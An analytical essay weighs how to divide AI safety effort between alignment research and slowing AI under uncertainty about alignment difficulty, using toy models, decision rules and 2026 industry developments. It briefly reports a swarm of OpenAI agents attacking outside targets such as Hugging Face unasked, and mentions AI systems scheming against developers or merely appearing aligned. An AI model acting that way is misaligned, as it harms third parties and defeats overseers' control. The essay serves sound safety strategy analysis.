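# Splitting safety effort between slowing AI and solving alignment when no one knows how hard alignment is

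## What is being split, and what is the case for doing both?

Some AI researchers worry that humans could lose control of advanced AI because companies will build systems that pursue goals nobody intended and that nobody can correct or shut down. People try to lower that risk in two ways. *Alignment* research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend and not seize control. *Capability restraint*, or restraint for short, means deliberately slowing, pausing or limiting the development of more capable AI, whether by one developer or many. Both need money, people, computing power and political effort, which are all scarce, so somebody has to decide how much goes to each without knowing how hard alignment will be.

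Slowing AI was long the neglected half. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* described a notable lack of interest in the idea in its author's part of the AI safety community. By 2026, senior people at the AI companies were arguing for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies must also slow their capabilities work so that prevention can keep up. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone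 to slow the AI race* (2026).

### Difficulty as a threshold

In a simple model, difficulty is a threshold that research has to reach. Let *alignment progress*, P, be the amount of useful knowledge about how to align AI that exists on the day someone builds a dangerous system. Let *alignment difficulty*, D, be the amount developers need to build that system safely. They can build it safely if P is at least D, but may lose control of it otherwise.

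Suppose researchers add 10 units of progress a year and the first dangerous system is five years away, so P will be 50. If D is 40, alignment is solved in time without any extra effort. If D is 60, research falls 10 units short, and either speeding it up to 12 units a year or delaying the system by one year would close the gap. If D is 500, small improvements of either kind would not be enough, because the research would take 50 years at 10 units a year.

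In practice, safety is a matter of degree. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, uses a similar picture in the third essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025). He notes that it works for any chosen safety standard, such as a given probability of failure. The bar is also specific to each system, and a more capable system may need much more alignment progress than its predecessor did.

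Others measure difficulty in time. *Understanding how hard alignment is*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides the number of years humanity would need to build aligned AGI, if it waited until it was more than 95% confident of safety, by the number of years it will take to build AGI on the current path. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.) If AGI is ten years off, a ratio of 3 would mean a wait of thirty years. This is easier to picture than "units of progress", but it combines how much knowledge the problem demands with how fast people are producing it. The threshold keeps those separate, which matters here because alignment research mainly increases the speed and slowing AI mainly adds time.

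Carlsmith makes a related distinction between the *problem profile* and the *competence profile*. The problem profile is the set of technical facts that make alignment easy or hard, such as which kinds of training lead an AI to scheme against its developers, and how much performance a company gives up by keeping an AI's reasoning readable to humans. Nobody controls these facts. The competence profile is the range of problem profiles under which our civilization would avoid failure, and it is much more up to us. The overall chance of success is the sum, over all possible problem profiles, of the probability of facing each one times the probability of avoiding failure under it. Carlsmith admits that ranking problem profiles on a single scale from easy to hard oversimplifies, since a technique that works in one hard world may fail in another.

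### Three security factors

Carlsmith names three "security factors" that make a civilization more competent in this sense. *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and predict how much risk a given kind of development involves, using tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts and structured safety arguments. *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

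He relates them using two points on a scale of AI capability. A developer's *capability frontier* is the most powerful system it has built so far, and its *safety range* is the most powerful system it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation estimates where both points are, and restraint holds the frontier back until the range has grown. He compares this to exploring a dark cave whose walls have patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime (safety progress) and a weak flashlight for finding it (risk evaluation), and they need the self-control to stand still until they have cleared the way (restraint).

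Risk evaluation doesn't clearly belong to either alignment or restraint. Carlsmith says it overlaps a good deal with safety progress, because making a system safe and knowing that it is safe are closely tied. But a regulator or a cautious company also needs it to decide when to stop development and when to resume. A budget that includes only research and slowdowns can easily leave it out.

Restraint is usually meant to gain time before developers build the system. It could also mean never building superintelligent agents, which Carlsmith classes as avoiding the alignment problem, though this would give up some of the benefits.

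### The forms restraint can take

In a later essay in the series (2026), Carlsmith distinguishes *individual* restraint, which one developer can exercise alone, from *collective* restraint, where several developers slow down because of an agreement among themselves or outside pressure.

The least demanding way for a single developer to slow down is what he calls burning a lead. A developer that is ahead of its rivals uses the lead to work on safety, and it can do so without falling behind only until they catch up. Anthropic's measures of late November 2026 are probably the nearest current case. The company moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next Claude model from November to January (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). It will also wait 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve future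 ones (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*), and it has paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Investors did not seem to mind, as the shares rose (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

A developer can also drop out of the race by slowing or stopping, even though it will fall behind. It might do so because the risk looks too high, or to reduce the competitive pressure on other developers. It can keep publishing safety research, and would probably have more resources for it, but the developers that stay in the race still pose the danger.

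This is why there is interest in slowing down collectively. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a situation where each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Carlsmith thinks the situation may be less grim than that. In his example of two countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if you build superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing therefore lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if your rival is rushing, but raises it from 10% to 50% if your rival is waiting. So each side may prefer to do what the other does, in which case neither has a reason to rush once both are going slow. That stability is lost if one side does not believe in the risk at all and would rush regardless.

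Companies could try to reach such an understanding among themselves. A letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged frontier labs to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify. Domestic regulation goes further because a government can compel companies to comply. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about this approach, and imagines a company submitting its safety case to a neutral regulator before each potentially dangerous step, much as aircraft makers do, while still competing and keeping its trade secrets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation that would include testing, outside evaluators inside companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself, though he opposes a general pause. The US government has already held up particular models. By July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), export controls had taken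 two Anthropic models offline for several weeks, and officials' concerns had delayed the full rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

An international agreement is the hardest kind of slowdown to achieve, but the only kind that could cover everybody. There is no neutral body that the US and China would both trust with the details of their best systems, so it is unclear who would decide when development may resume. Hidden research is another problem. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He still thinks a large coalition could keep secret projects from catching up for at least a few years by controlling chips. More than 1,200 employees of AI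 companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for such a slowdown. The blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they want the means to slow down later and are not calling for a slowdown now.

### Four budgets

"How should we split our effort?" has no single answer until someone says whose effort. At least four budgets are in play.

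A donor's money is the most flexible, since it can go to a research group this year and a policy organisation the next. It is also usually a small part of the total, so the donor's best split depends on what everyone else funds and can be very different from the best split for the whole field. Suppose the best split for the field were half and half, and everyone else was putting 80% into alignment. A donor with 5% of the total would then do best to give all of it to restraint, and alignment would still have about three quarters of the money.

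A field's researchers are harder to move because they have particular skills and interests. Someone who studies the insides of neural networks will not necessarily make a good treaty negotiator. People first made the portfolio argument about how to allocate researchers. Viktoriya Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that research teams should work from different assumptions about future AI, so that at least some of them turn out to be right. *Saturating the difficulty levels of alignment* applies the idea to the difficulty of alignment, and proposes spreading researchers over approaches in proportion to how likely each level of difficulty is. Both proposals divide people within research and leave open how many should work on slowing AI down.

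A company's computing power is another kind of budget. The same chips can train a stronger model, serve customers or run safety experiments. Restraint partly means not running certain jobs, which frees chips for alignment, but the company loses revenue and its lead shrinks.

A government also splits its political effort, which includes legislative time, diplomatic attention and the public's patience. Money cannot easily replace it. Carlsmith calls political will the first and most central bottleneck to serious restraint. It has been scarce in the US. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that AI legislation had largely stalled but might move when Democrats take control of Congress in January. A government that uses its one opening to pass a weak law may wait years for another opening.

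### The argument

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early example of how to plan a safety strategy without knowing how hard alignment is. It describes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic ones, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control systems much more capable than people, so nobody should build them. Anthropic said it did not know which was true and would therefore take a "portfolio approach" to its research. For a "near-pessimistic" case, it suggested that everyone put their efforts into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime, which combines slowing AI with work on alignment. Carlsmith, writing three years later, supports serious effort on both and disagrees with the advocates who would put almost everything into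 restraint.

Written out as steps, with the question that tests each one, the argument for doing both runs as follows.

1. No one knows how hard alignment is. To test this, one looks at the evidence on difficulty and asks how wide a range of estimates it really leaves open.
2. Alignment work pays off most if the problem is tractable, meaning that extra research could clear the bar before someone builds a dangerous system. If that is right, the best split ought to move as alignment looks harder, and one can ask in which direction and how far.
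3. Restraint pays off most if the problem needs more time than the current pace allows. But time helps only if researchers make progress in it. If research time is all that restraint buys, does difficulty still matter to the choice?
4. People have to commit their effort before they know the difficulty. The obvious challenge is that they could spend first on finding out, and choose afterwards.
5. Therefore they should do both.

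The last step needs more support than the four before it. Someone who does not know which of two equally priced lottery tickets will win gains nothing on average by buying one of each. So the argument needs a reason why uncertainty about difficulty would favour a split, and an account of when backing a single strategy would be better. It also assumes that the two kinds of work do not interfere with each other, but they might. Research can speed up development of the systems it is meant to make safe, and some forms of restraint could do harm of their own.

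The premises are also less certain in two settings. A company can reassign its chips from month to month, so the claim that it must commit before it knows how hard alignment is (step 4) is less obvious for computing power than for a career or a treaty. And if AI systems come to do most of the alignment research, the amount of progress in a year could change a great deal, and with it the value of both more research and more delay (steps 2 and 3). Carlsmith thinks the amount of time those systems had would still matter.

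## Why would uncertainty about difficulty favour a split?

People divide resources between uncertain options for two reasons. One is dislike of risk, which leads investors to hold a mix of shares because its value varies less than that of a single share. The other is diminishing returns, which means that each further unit spent on an option adds less than the one before. When the question is whether humanity survives, dislike of risk gives almost no reason to split, so the case for pursuing both alignment and restraint has to rest on diminishing returns, even though its advocates often talk about portfolios and hedging.

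### Why the investor's reason does not carry over

Suppose an investor can buy two shares with the same expected return, one of which does well in hot summers and the other in cold ones. Buying some of each gives the same expected return as buying only one, but the result varies less. Lower variance is valuable because money matters more to people when they have less of it, so losing £10,000 hurts more than gaining £10,000 helps. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, the economist Charles Manski (2025) writes that an investor who maximises expected utility diversifies if the possible returns are spread widely enough and the investor is risk averse enough.

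Survival is different because it doesn't come in degrees. If survival counts as 1 and catastrophe as 0, expected utility is the probability of survival. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be solvable or too hard, and compare two plans. One gives a 50% chance of survival in either case. The other gives 80% if alignment is solvable and 20% if it is too hard. Both plans give a 50% chance of survival overall, so the first is no safer for having the same chance in both cases.

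Manski's *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009) presents a thought experiment in which a disease called x-pox infects everyone in a community and kills anyone who goes untreated. Doctors have two treatments and know that exactly one of them works, but not which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency can give everyone the same treatment, in which case everyone lives or everyone dies, or it can give each treatment to half the population, so that half are certain to live. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either.

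The agency has that choice because different people can have different outcomes. But if humans lose control to misaligned AI, everyone shares the result. Manski notes a similar limit in climate policy, where governments could apply different rules to different emitters, but emissions anywhere affect the whole planet's climate. A funder can divide money between alignment and restraint, but can't guarantee that half the world survives by doing so.

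Some failures of advanced AI would be partial, so someone who cares about how good the future is, as well as whether there is one, may have a reason to avoid variance. That reason has little to do with catastrophe risk, which people usually define as the probability of an irreversible loss of control.

Krakovna ended her 2017 case for a research portfolio by warning that safety is too important to put all the eggs in one basket. Importance alone doesn't justify diversifying. If one plan has a 70% chance of saving everybody and another has 30%, raising the stakes makes the 70% plan more attractive. Her other reason, that at least some teams should turn out to be right, is better because it rests on diminishing returns. If one good team is enough to exploit a correct assumption, a second team with the same assumption adds little, while a team with a different assumption could succeed where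 the first would fail.

### A model with two worlds

A simple model shows how much the case for a split depends on returns to spending. Suppose alignment is tractable with probability p and hard otherwise. Alignment work helps only if alignment is tractable, in which case spending the whole budget on it would raise the chance of survival by e. Restraint helps only if alignment is hard, in which case spending the whole budget on it would raise that chance by h. Let a be the share of the budget spent on alignment, with the remaining 1 − a going to restraint. The model is crude, since each strategy probably helps a little in both cases, and slowing AI also gives alignment researchers more time.

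With constant returns, half the budget has half the effect, and the expected gain in survival is

pea + (1 − p)h(1 − a).

This is a straight line in a, so its highest point is at one end. The best plan is to put everything into alignment if pe is larger than (1 − p)h, and everything into restraint if it is smaller. If p = 0.7 and e and h are both 30 percentage points, putting everything into alignment adds 21 points to the chance of survival, and putting everything into restraint adds 9. Splitting effort 70/30 to match the probabilities adds only 17.4.

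Matching the probabilities is a natural mistake. *Lawful Uncertainty*, on Read the Sequences, retells an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky in which people guessed whether the next card would be red or blue. The order was random and 70% of the cards were blue, so always guessing blue would have been right 70% of the time. People tended instead to guess blue about 70% of the time and red about 30%, which is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Even when they earned a nickel for each correct guess over a thousand rounds, people guessed blue only 76% of the time. The 17.4 points in the survival example are 58% of 30, for the same reason.

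With diminishing returns, the first units spent on restraint may do more good than the last units spent on alignment, even if alignment looks like the better strategy overall. The best split is the one at which the next unit would add the same amount to expected survival on either side. If it would add more on one side, shifting some spending there would help.

How far this pulls the split away from all-in depends on how quickly returns fall. Suppose they are logarithmic, so that every doubling of effort adds the same amount. The next unit is then worth an amount proportional to pe/a in alignment and to (1 − p)h/(1 − a) in restraint. Setting the two equal gives

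a = pe / (pe + (1 − p)h).

Square-root returns, where four times the effort has twice the effect, fall more slowly. Omitting a shared constant factor, the next unit is then worth pe/√a in alignment and (1 − p)h/√(1 − a) in restraint. Setting these equal and squaring both sides gives the same formula, but with pe and (1 − p)h each squared.

The table shows the best share of effort to give alignment when p = 0.7, first with the two strategies equally powerful in the worlds where they help, then with restraint three times as powerful as alignment.

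| Returns | e = h | e = 0.1, h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 0% |
| Square-root | 84% | 38% |
| Logarithmic | 70% | 44% |

The proposal in Section 1 for spreading out alignment researchers matches effort to the probabilities. Matching is right in only one cell of the table, where returns are logarithmic and e equals h. In the other cells it can be badly wrong. In the right-hand column, for example, someone who is 70% confident that alignment is tractable should still give alignment work less than half the budget.

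Diminishing returns do not always justify much of a split. If doubling the effort raises the effect by 68%, returns diminish, but the best share for alignment with e = h is still 97%. If returns fall faster than logarithmically, the best split is closer to even than the probabilities are. For example, it is about 60/40 if the value of the next unit of effort is inversely proportional to the square of the effort already made. Anyone defending a particular split therefore has to say how steeply returns diminish.

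The rule of matching probabilities also gives weight to worlds where effort is wasted. Anthropic avoided this in its 2023 portfolio by aiming its research mainly at the intermediate scenarios, where it thought safety research was most likely to make a large difference. The same reasoning applies to a split between alignment and restraint. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to a world where AI is safe whatever anyone does, 30% to one where extra alignment work could change the outcome, and 30% to one where only restraint could. The first world adds nothing to the value of either strategy, so with logarithmic returns and equal effects, the best split is half and half. Matching probabilities would suggest 70/30 if the first two worlds were grouped together as "alignment is tractable".

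In *We can do better than argmax*, Gavin and Jan defend a looser version of the heuristic. "Argmax" is their name for giving everything to the option with the highest estimated value. They propose that a community of people who want to do good spread its resources by "softmax" instead, giving each option a share that rises exponentially with its estimated value. A setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the shares favour the option with the highest estimate, starts high to spread effort widely and is lowered as the community learns more.

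The temperature is hard to choose. With expected gains of 21 points for alignment and 9 for restraint, a temperature of 0.05 gives alignment 92% of the effort, a temperature of 0.1 gives it 77%, and a temperature of 1 gives it 53%. Nothing about survival determines which to use. Gavin and Jan list several reasons for spreading effort, including diminishing returns, poor fit between people and jobs, and the value of exploring, but they concede that a perfectly informed maximiser could take all of these into account directly. Their proposal is best read as an approximation for when nobody can do that calculation, rather than as a separate reason to split.

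Their distinction between the next unit of resources and the total is more convincing. Someone placing one more researcher needs to know only which option gains more from that researcher now, but dividing a whole field's resources requires knowing how returns change as each option receives more. Those changes also matter when many people each back the option they think best. The entry *Philanthropic diversification* warns that their combined giving may push that option well into diminishing returns, even if no single donor is large enough to do so.

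### Why returns may be logarithmic

Section 1 described alignment difficulty as a threshold, and thresholds do not obviously produce diminishing returns. If everyone knew that alignment needed exactly 60 units of progress, the first 59 would achieve nothing, the 60th would solve alignment, and any more would be wasted. The best plan would be to make exactly 60 units of progress if the available effort allowed it, and otherwise to put no effort into alignment.

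If we don't know where the threshold lies, this step becomes a curve. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote a series of essays on how to prioritise research, described the idea in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, published by the Global Priorities Project. He was considering problems that we need to solve only once and that are unlike any we have solved before, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. We may not know even the order of magnitude of their difficulty. As a rough test, he suggested that we should be no more than 30% confident that the difficulty lies within any given tenfold range.

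Someone that ignorant has little reason to favour one order of magnitude over the next. So the simplest belief to work with is log-uniform, which gives each doubling of difficulty the same probability within some range. Let x be the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest. The chance that z units of effort are enough is then the fraction of the range, on a logarithmic scale, that lies below z:

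chance of success = log(z/x) / log(y/x).

If difficulty lies between 1 and 1,000 units, 10 units of effort give a 33% chance of success, 100 give 67%, and 1,000 are certain to be enough. (This range narrowly fails the 30% test, which needs a range of a little over 2,000 to 1, though Cotton-Barratt allows for stricter or looser versions.) Each doubling adds about 10 percentage points, whether it goes from 1 unit to 2 or from 500 to 1,000, so the 11th unit adds about 1.4 points and the 101st about 0.14. Early units add more because the true difficulty is more likely to fall within the part of the range each one covers, not because research slows down.

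Uncertainty about difficulty best supports a split if restraint has an unknown threshold too, since nobody knows how much political effort it would take to get a slowdown that lasts long enough. Suppose both thresholds have the range of 1 to 1,000 units and the budget is 1,000 units. Half the budget then achieves 90% of what the whole budget would on either strategy. With p = 0.7 and both effects at 30 points, spending everything on alignment adds 21 points to the chance of survival, a 70/30 split adds about 27.3, and an even split adds about 27.0. Getting the ratio somewhat wrong therefore matters much less than leaving restraint with nothing.

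The advantage of splitting shrinks when the budget is small compared with the range of plausible difficulties. With 10 units, a 70/30 split between alignment and restraint adds about 7.3 points, while putting everything into alignment adds 7.0. With 2 units, restraint would get only 0.6, which is below the lowest plausible difficulty, so putting everything into alignment does better. A split makes sense only if each share is big enough to have some chance of working.

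The curve so far describes beliefs about a single problem, and work on that problem could still fail for a long time and then suddenly succeed. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that a field made up of many separate problems should show logarithmic returns in practice as well. Suppose a field has about as many problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty, and harder problems are no more valuable than easier ones. Solving all the problems at one level then takes about ten times as much effort as at the level below and yields roughly the same benefit. So each tenfold increase in effort adds roughly the same benefit.

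The conclusion holds roughly even if people don't tackle the problems in the best order, though returns may then fall more slowly. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a field has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, and researchers work on all of them at once. As total effort rises from 1,000 units to 2,000, the value of the next unit of effort falls by a factor of about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems, which span a wider range of difficulty, it falls by a factor of 1.9.

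Cotton-Barratt mentions lobbying for a range of related policy changes as another area where the pattern might hold, which would cover some work on restraint. Evaluation rules, reporting duties and chip controls look like separate problems of different difficulty. But he excludes fields where one success dwarfs the rest, and an international agreement to pause might matter more than everything else put together. Alignment could be excluded for the same reason if most of the risk comes from one problem, such as telling whether a capable system is deceiving its developers. He also says the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field.

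### Where the logarithm breaks down

The most important assumption is that success is possible. One reader of the Global Priorities Project post questioned this by asking how long to practise a levitation spell before expecting it to work. Cotton-Barratt agreed that he had assumed the task could be done, and said one can multiply the value of the work by the probability that it can. In the two-world model, p already accounts for the possibility of an impossible task if "hard" means that no feasible amount of research would be enough.

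But p should then fall as researchers spend effort without success. Suppose someone starts out 70% confident that alignment is tractable, with a difficulty between 1 and 1,000 units if so. Researchers spend 100 units and do not solve it. That was certain to happen if alignment is hard and had a one-in-three chance of happening if it is tractable, so confidence that it is tractable should drop to about 44%. If it is tractable, its difficulty must be between 100 and 1,000 units, and doubling the total effort by spending another 100 units has a 30% chance of being enough. The overall chance that the next 100 units will solve it is therefore 13%. This calculation assumes that people would recognise success, but they might not, because a system that only appears aligned could pass the same tests as one that is.

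Known bounds on difficulty also affect how the chance of success rises with effort. Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task with one part of unknown difficulty and a routine part that will certainly take 1,000 units of effort. Effort below 1,000 units achieves nothing, and the chance of success may rise steeply just above that point. Alignment could be like this if any convincing safety case requires years of testing, however clever the underlying method. He also gives the opposite example, in which people know a slow method that takes 100,000 units and hope to find a quicker one. Returns may be roughly logarithmic for a while, then jump when there is enough effort to complete the slow method. A lower bound makes small contributions less useful on their own, which can be a reason to concentrate effort instead of splitting it.

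The formula also can't be applied directly to a yearly budget. It uses the logarithm of all the effort people have ever put in, so the best shares are shares of the running total. Suppose the target is 70/30, and people have so far put 90 units into alignment and 10 into restraint. With 20 more units to spend, the targets for the new total of 120 would be 84 and 36. Alignment is already past its target, so all 20 new units should go to restraint. Someone who accepts the 70/30 formula and is fairly optimistic about alignment could therefore still want all of this year's money to go into slowing AI.

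Under logarithmic returns, a mistake in the estimated range of difficulty changes the best split only slightly. The split depends on how much each doubling of effort adds, and this changes slowly as the range widens. If the hardest plausible case for alignment is 10,000 units instead of 1,000, each doubling of alignment effort adds about 7.5 points instead of 10. With everything else unchanged, this tenfold error lowers alignment's best share only from 70% to 64%. In another essay in the series, Cotton-Barratt argues more generally that because difficulty enters through a logarithm, a bad guess about how much work remains rarely changes the value of working on a problem by more than a factor of about ten.

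He makes exceptions for problems that are probably impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, and problems that are certain to be hard, like sending people to other stars. Much of the disagreement about alignment is over whether it belongs in one of those groups. People who think alignment might be easy and might be extremely hard can tolerate a lot of error about the range, but those who are sure it is like travelling to the stars would not use this range.

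### Choosing without a probability

All of this requires a value for p. Some people would say nobody can give a credible one, since no one has built a superintelligent system and experts disagree widely about what would happen. Decision theorists have rules for this situation that are based only on what could happen in each possible world, not on how likely each world is. Two well-known rules lead to a split even with constant returns, but the splits are very different.

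The *maximin* rule is to choose the plan whose worst possible outcome is best. The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A plan's regret in a given world is how far its outcome falls short of the best achievable in that world.

For example, suppose alignment work can raise the chance of survival by up to 30 percentage points in the tractable world (e = 0.3), and restraint can raise it by up to 10 points in the hard world (h = 0.1). Returns are constant, and survival is equally likely in both worlds if nobody does anything. The table's figures are percentage points of survival probability.

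| Alignment's share | Gain if tractable | Gain if hard | Smallest gain | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 75% | 22.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 15 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

Minimax regret gives alignment 75% of the effort. Each unit taken from alignment loses three times as much in the tractable world as each unit taken from restraint loses in the hard world, so the rule takes less from alignment. In Manski's general formula for two options, an option's share is the most it could gain over the other, divided by the sum of that figure and the most the other could gain over it. Here, alignment's share is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1).

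Maximin gives alignment only 25% of the budget. The rule makes the lower of the two survival chances as high as possible, regardless of how much better things could have gone. It takes three units of restraint to add as much in the hard world as one unit of alignment adds in the tractable one, so restraint gets most of the budget because it is less effective. That seems a strange way to plan, and it is a reason to be wary of maximin here.

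The maximin result is also fragile because it assumes that survival is equally likely in both worlds before any effort. That is hard to believe, since a world where alignment is hard is presumably more dangerous. If the chance of survival without any effort is 60% in the tractable world and 20% in the hard one, the hard world is the worst case under every plan, and maximin requires putting all effort into restraint. If the starting chances are equal but there is a third world in which neither strategy helps, the worst outcome is the same under every plan, so maximin cannot rank them. Minimax regret still gives alignment 75% of the effort in both cases, because a world's starting chance cancels out when comparing plans within that world, and every plan has zero regret in the third world.

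Manski favours minimax regret because a plan with a small maximum regret is close to the best available in every world. But the rule is sensitive to which worlds are on the list. If someone adds a far-fetched world in which alignment work would raise survival by 90 points, alignment's share rises to 90%, however unlikely that world is. People who leave out probabilities still have to judge which possibilities are serious enough to include, and that is a lot like assigning probabilities.

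A separate argument for an even split comes from a result by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal, which the post *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises. It concerns investors who don't trust their own estimates of how each investment will perform. As that distrust grows, and if it applies equally to all the options, the best cautious portfolio approaches equal shares. For alignment and restraint, that would mean half each. However, the result uses measures of risk, one of which directly penalises variation in returns, and the post's author accepts in the discussion below it that the result may depend on risk aversion. If it does, it has the same weakness as the investor's argument when the only outcomes are survival and catastrophe.

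Anyone with even a rough idea of the probabilities can also do worse by ignoring them. With the figures in the table and p = 0.7, going all-in on alignment adds 21 points to the chance of survival, while the minimax-regret split adds 16.5 and the maximin split adds 7.5. Under constant returns, choosing between the strategies doesn't require an exact value of p. Going all-in on alignment is best whenever p is above 25%, so someone unsure whether p is 40% or 90% would choose it either way.

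## If slowing AI only buys research time, does difficulty matter?

The two-world model in Section 2 treated alignment work and restraint as competing options, each useful in a different world. But many people want to slow AI down because alignment researchers need more time. On that view, restraint is an input to alignment research, as funding is, so both help in the same worlds. The best split then depends on how much progress each kind of spending produces. Under fairly simple assumptions, it doesn't depend on how hard alignment is.

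### Time multiplied by people

A rough formula from an online debate, over whether to campaign for alignment funding or for regulation, puts alignment progress A (the P of Section 1) at

A = T√N,

where T is the time left before someone builds a dangerous system and N is the number of trained alignment researchers. Doubling the time doubles progress. Doubling the researchers multiplies it by only √2, or about 1.4, since people duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. If a slowdown doubled the time and the field used it to train twice as many people, progress would rise by a factor of 2√2, or about 2.8. Getting the same increase from funding alone would take eight times as many researchers, and so roughly eight times the money.

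The formula's author also compared the costs, using figures for 2024. Safety spending was then at most $0.2 billion a year, so eight times as much would be at most $1.6 billion. Doubling the time might mean holding AI companies back by ten years, which would cost them perhaps $5,000 billion, and they would fight it. These were guesses, and spending on both safety and AI infrastructure has since grown. The amounts that *AI safety funder bulletin* expects the main funders to give in 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, though some of that is double-counted and a good part will go to things other than alignment research. The author had put infrastructure spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $235 billion a year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,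 2026) gives up to $828 billion for five companies. If the cost of a ten-year delay has risen in proportion, it is now more than $15,000 billion.

So safety funders may already have reached the $1.6 billion required in the comparison, but that doesn't mean alignment research is going 2.8 times as fast. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. By the formula, that doubling made research about 40% faster. Funding can grow much faster than the number of people trained to use it, at least while the researchers are human (Section 9 discusses AI researchers).

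The cost comparison also confuses the companies' costs with the donor's. A donor who campaigns for a slowdown does not pay the companies' $15,000 billion. That figure indicates how hard the companies will resist, but the donor's split depends on how much extra time each dollar of campaigning buys.

### Why difficulty drops out

Suppose a share r of a fixed budget goes to restraint and the rest to alignment research. Let the number of researchers be proportional to alignment spending, and let time grow as restraint spending to the power c. Leaving out constants,

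A = r^c × (1 − r)^0.5.

Progress is greatest when shifting a little money either way makes no difference, which happens when c/r = 0.5/(1 − r). Solving for r gives restraint's best share:

r = c / (c + 0.5).

If c is 0.1, doubling restraint spending lengthens the time available by about 7%, or eight or nine months for a system ten years away, and restraint should get 17% of the budget. If c is 0.5, doubling it lengthens the time by 41%, or about four years for the same system, and restraint should get half.

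This formula doesn't include difficulty. Alignment succeeds if progress A reaches the unknown difficulty D, so more progress can never lower the chance of success. The split that produces the most progress is therefore at least as good as any other, whatever someone believes about D. An optimist and a pessimist who agree about c and the exponent on researchers should choose the same split. If they choose different splits, they must disagree about politics or how research works, or one of them must think slowing AI does more than buy time.

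Difficulty does affect how much a bad split matters. With c at 0.1, an even split produces about 86% as much progress as the best one. Under the log-uniform belief from Section 2, with difficulty anywhere from 1 to 1,000 units, that shortfall lowers the chance of success by only about two percentage points. But the even split fails where the best split would succeed if D lies between what the two achieve, and every split fails if D is far out of reach.

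The result also survives a more pessimistic view of research, in which each discovery makes the next one harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a standard equation from economics for the growth of technology:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β).

Here S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent λ is lower when researchers get in each other's way, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. The √N in the simple formula corresponds to λ = 0.5. With a steady number of researchers and little knowledge to begin with, the equation makes progress proportional to (T × S^λ)^(1/β). The paper mentions a β estimate of 3.1 for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015, based on the assumption that researchers don't get in each other's way at all. At that value, doubling the time multiplies knowledge by only 1.25. But the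 exponent 1/β applies to the whole product of T and S^λ, so it doesn't change which split is best.

The rule for r is only a local approximation, describing small changes around an existing level of restraint spending. Taken literally, r^c implies that there would be no time at all without restraint spending, which is wrong. For the first dollar spent on restraint, the effects can be compared directly. If alignment has the whole budget, moving 1% of it to restraint reduces progress by about 0.5%, so the move is worthwhile only if it lengthens the time by more than 0.5%, or about 18 days in ten years. If it can't, all of the money should stay in alignment, again regardless of difficulty.

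If the number of researchers grows in proportion to the time available, a delay adds researchers as well as time, and restraint's share rises from 17% to 23% at c = 0.1 and from 50% to 60% at c = 0.5. But the extra time may be less productive than ordinary time. The full formula weights each moment by how much researchers can learn from the AI systems that exist then. If each year added by restraint were worth only a quarter of an ordinary year, restraint's share at c = 0.5 would fall from 50% to 20%.

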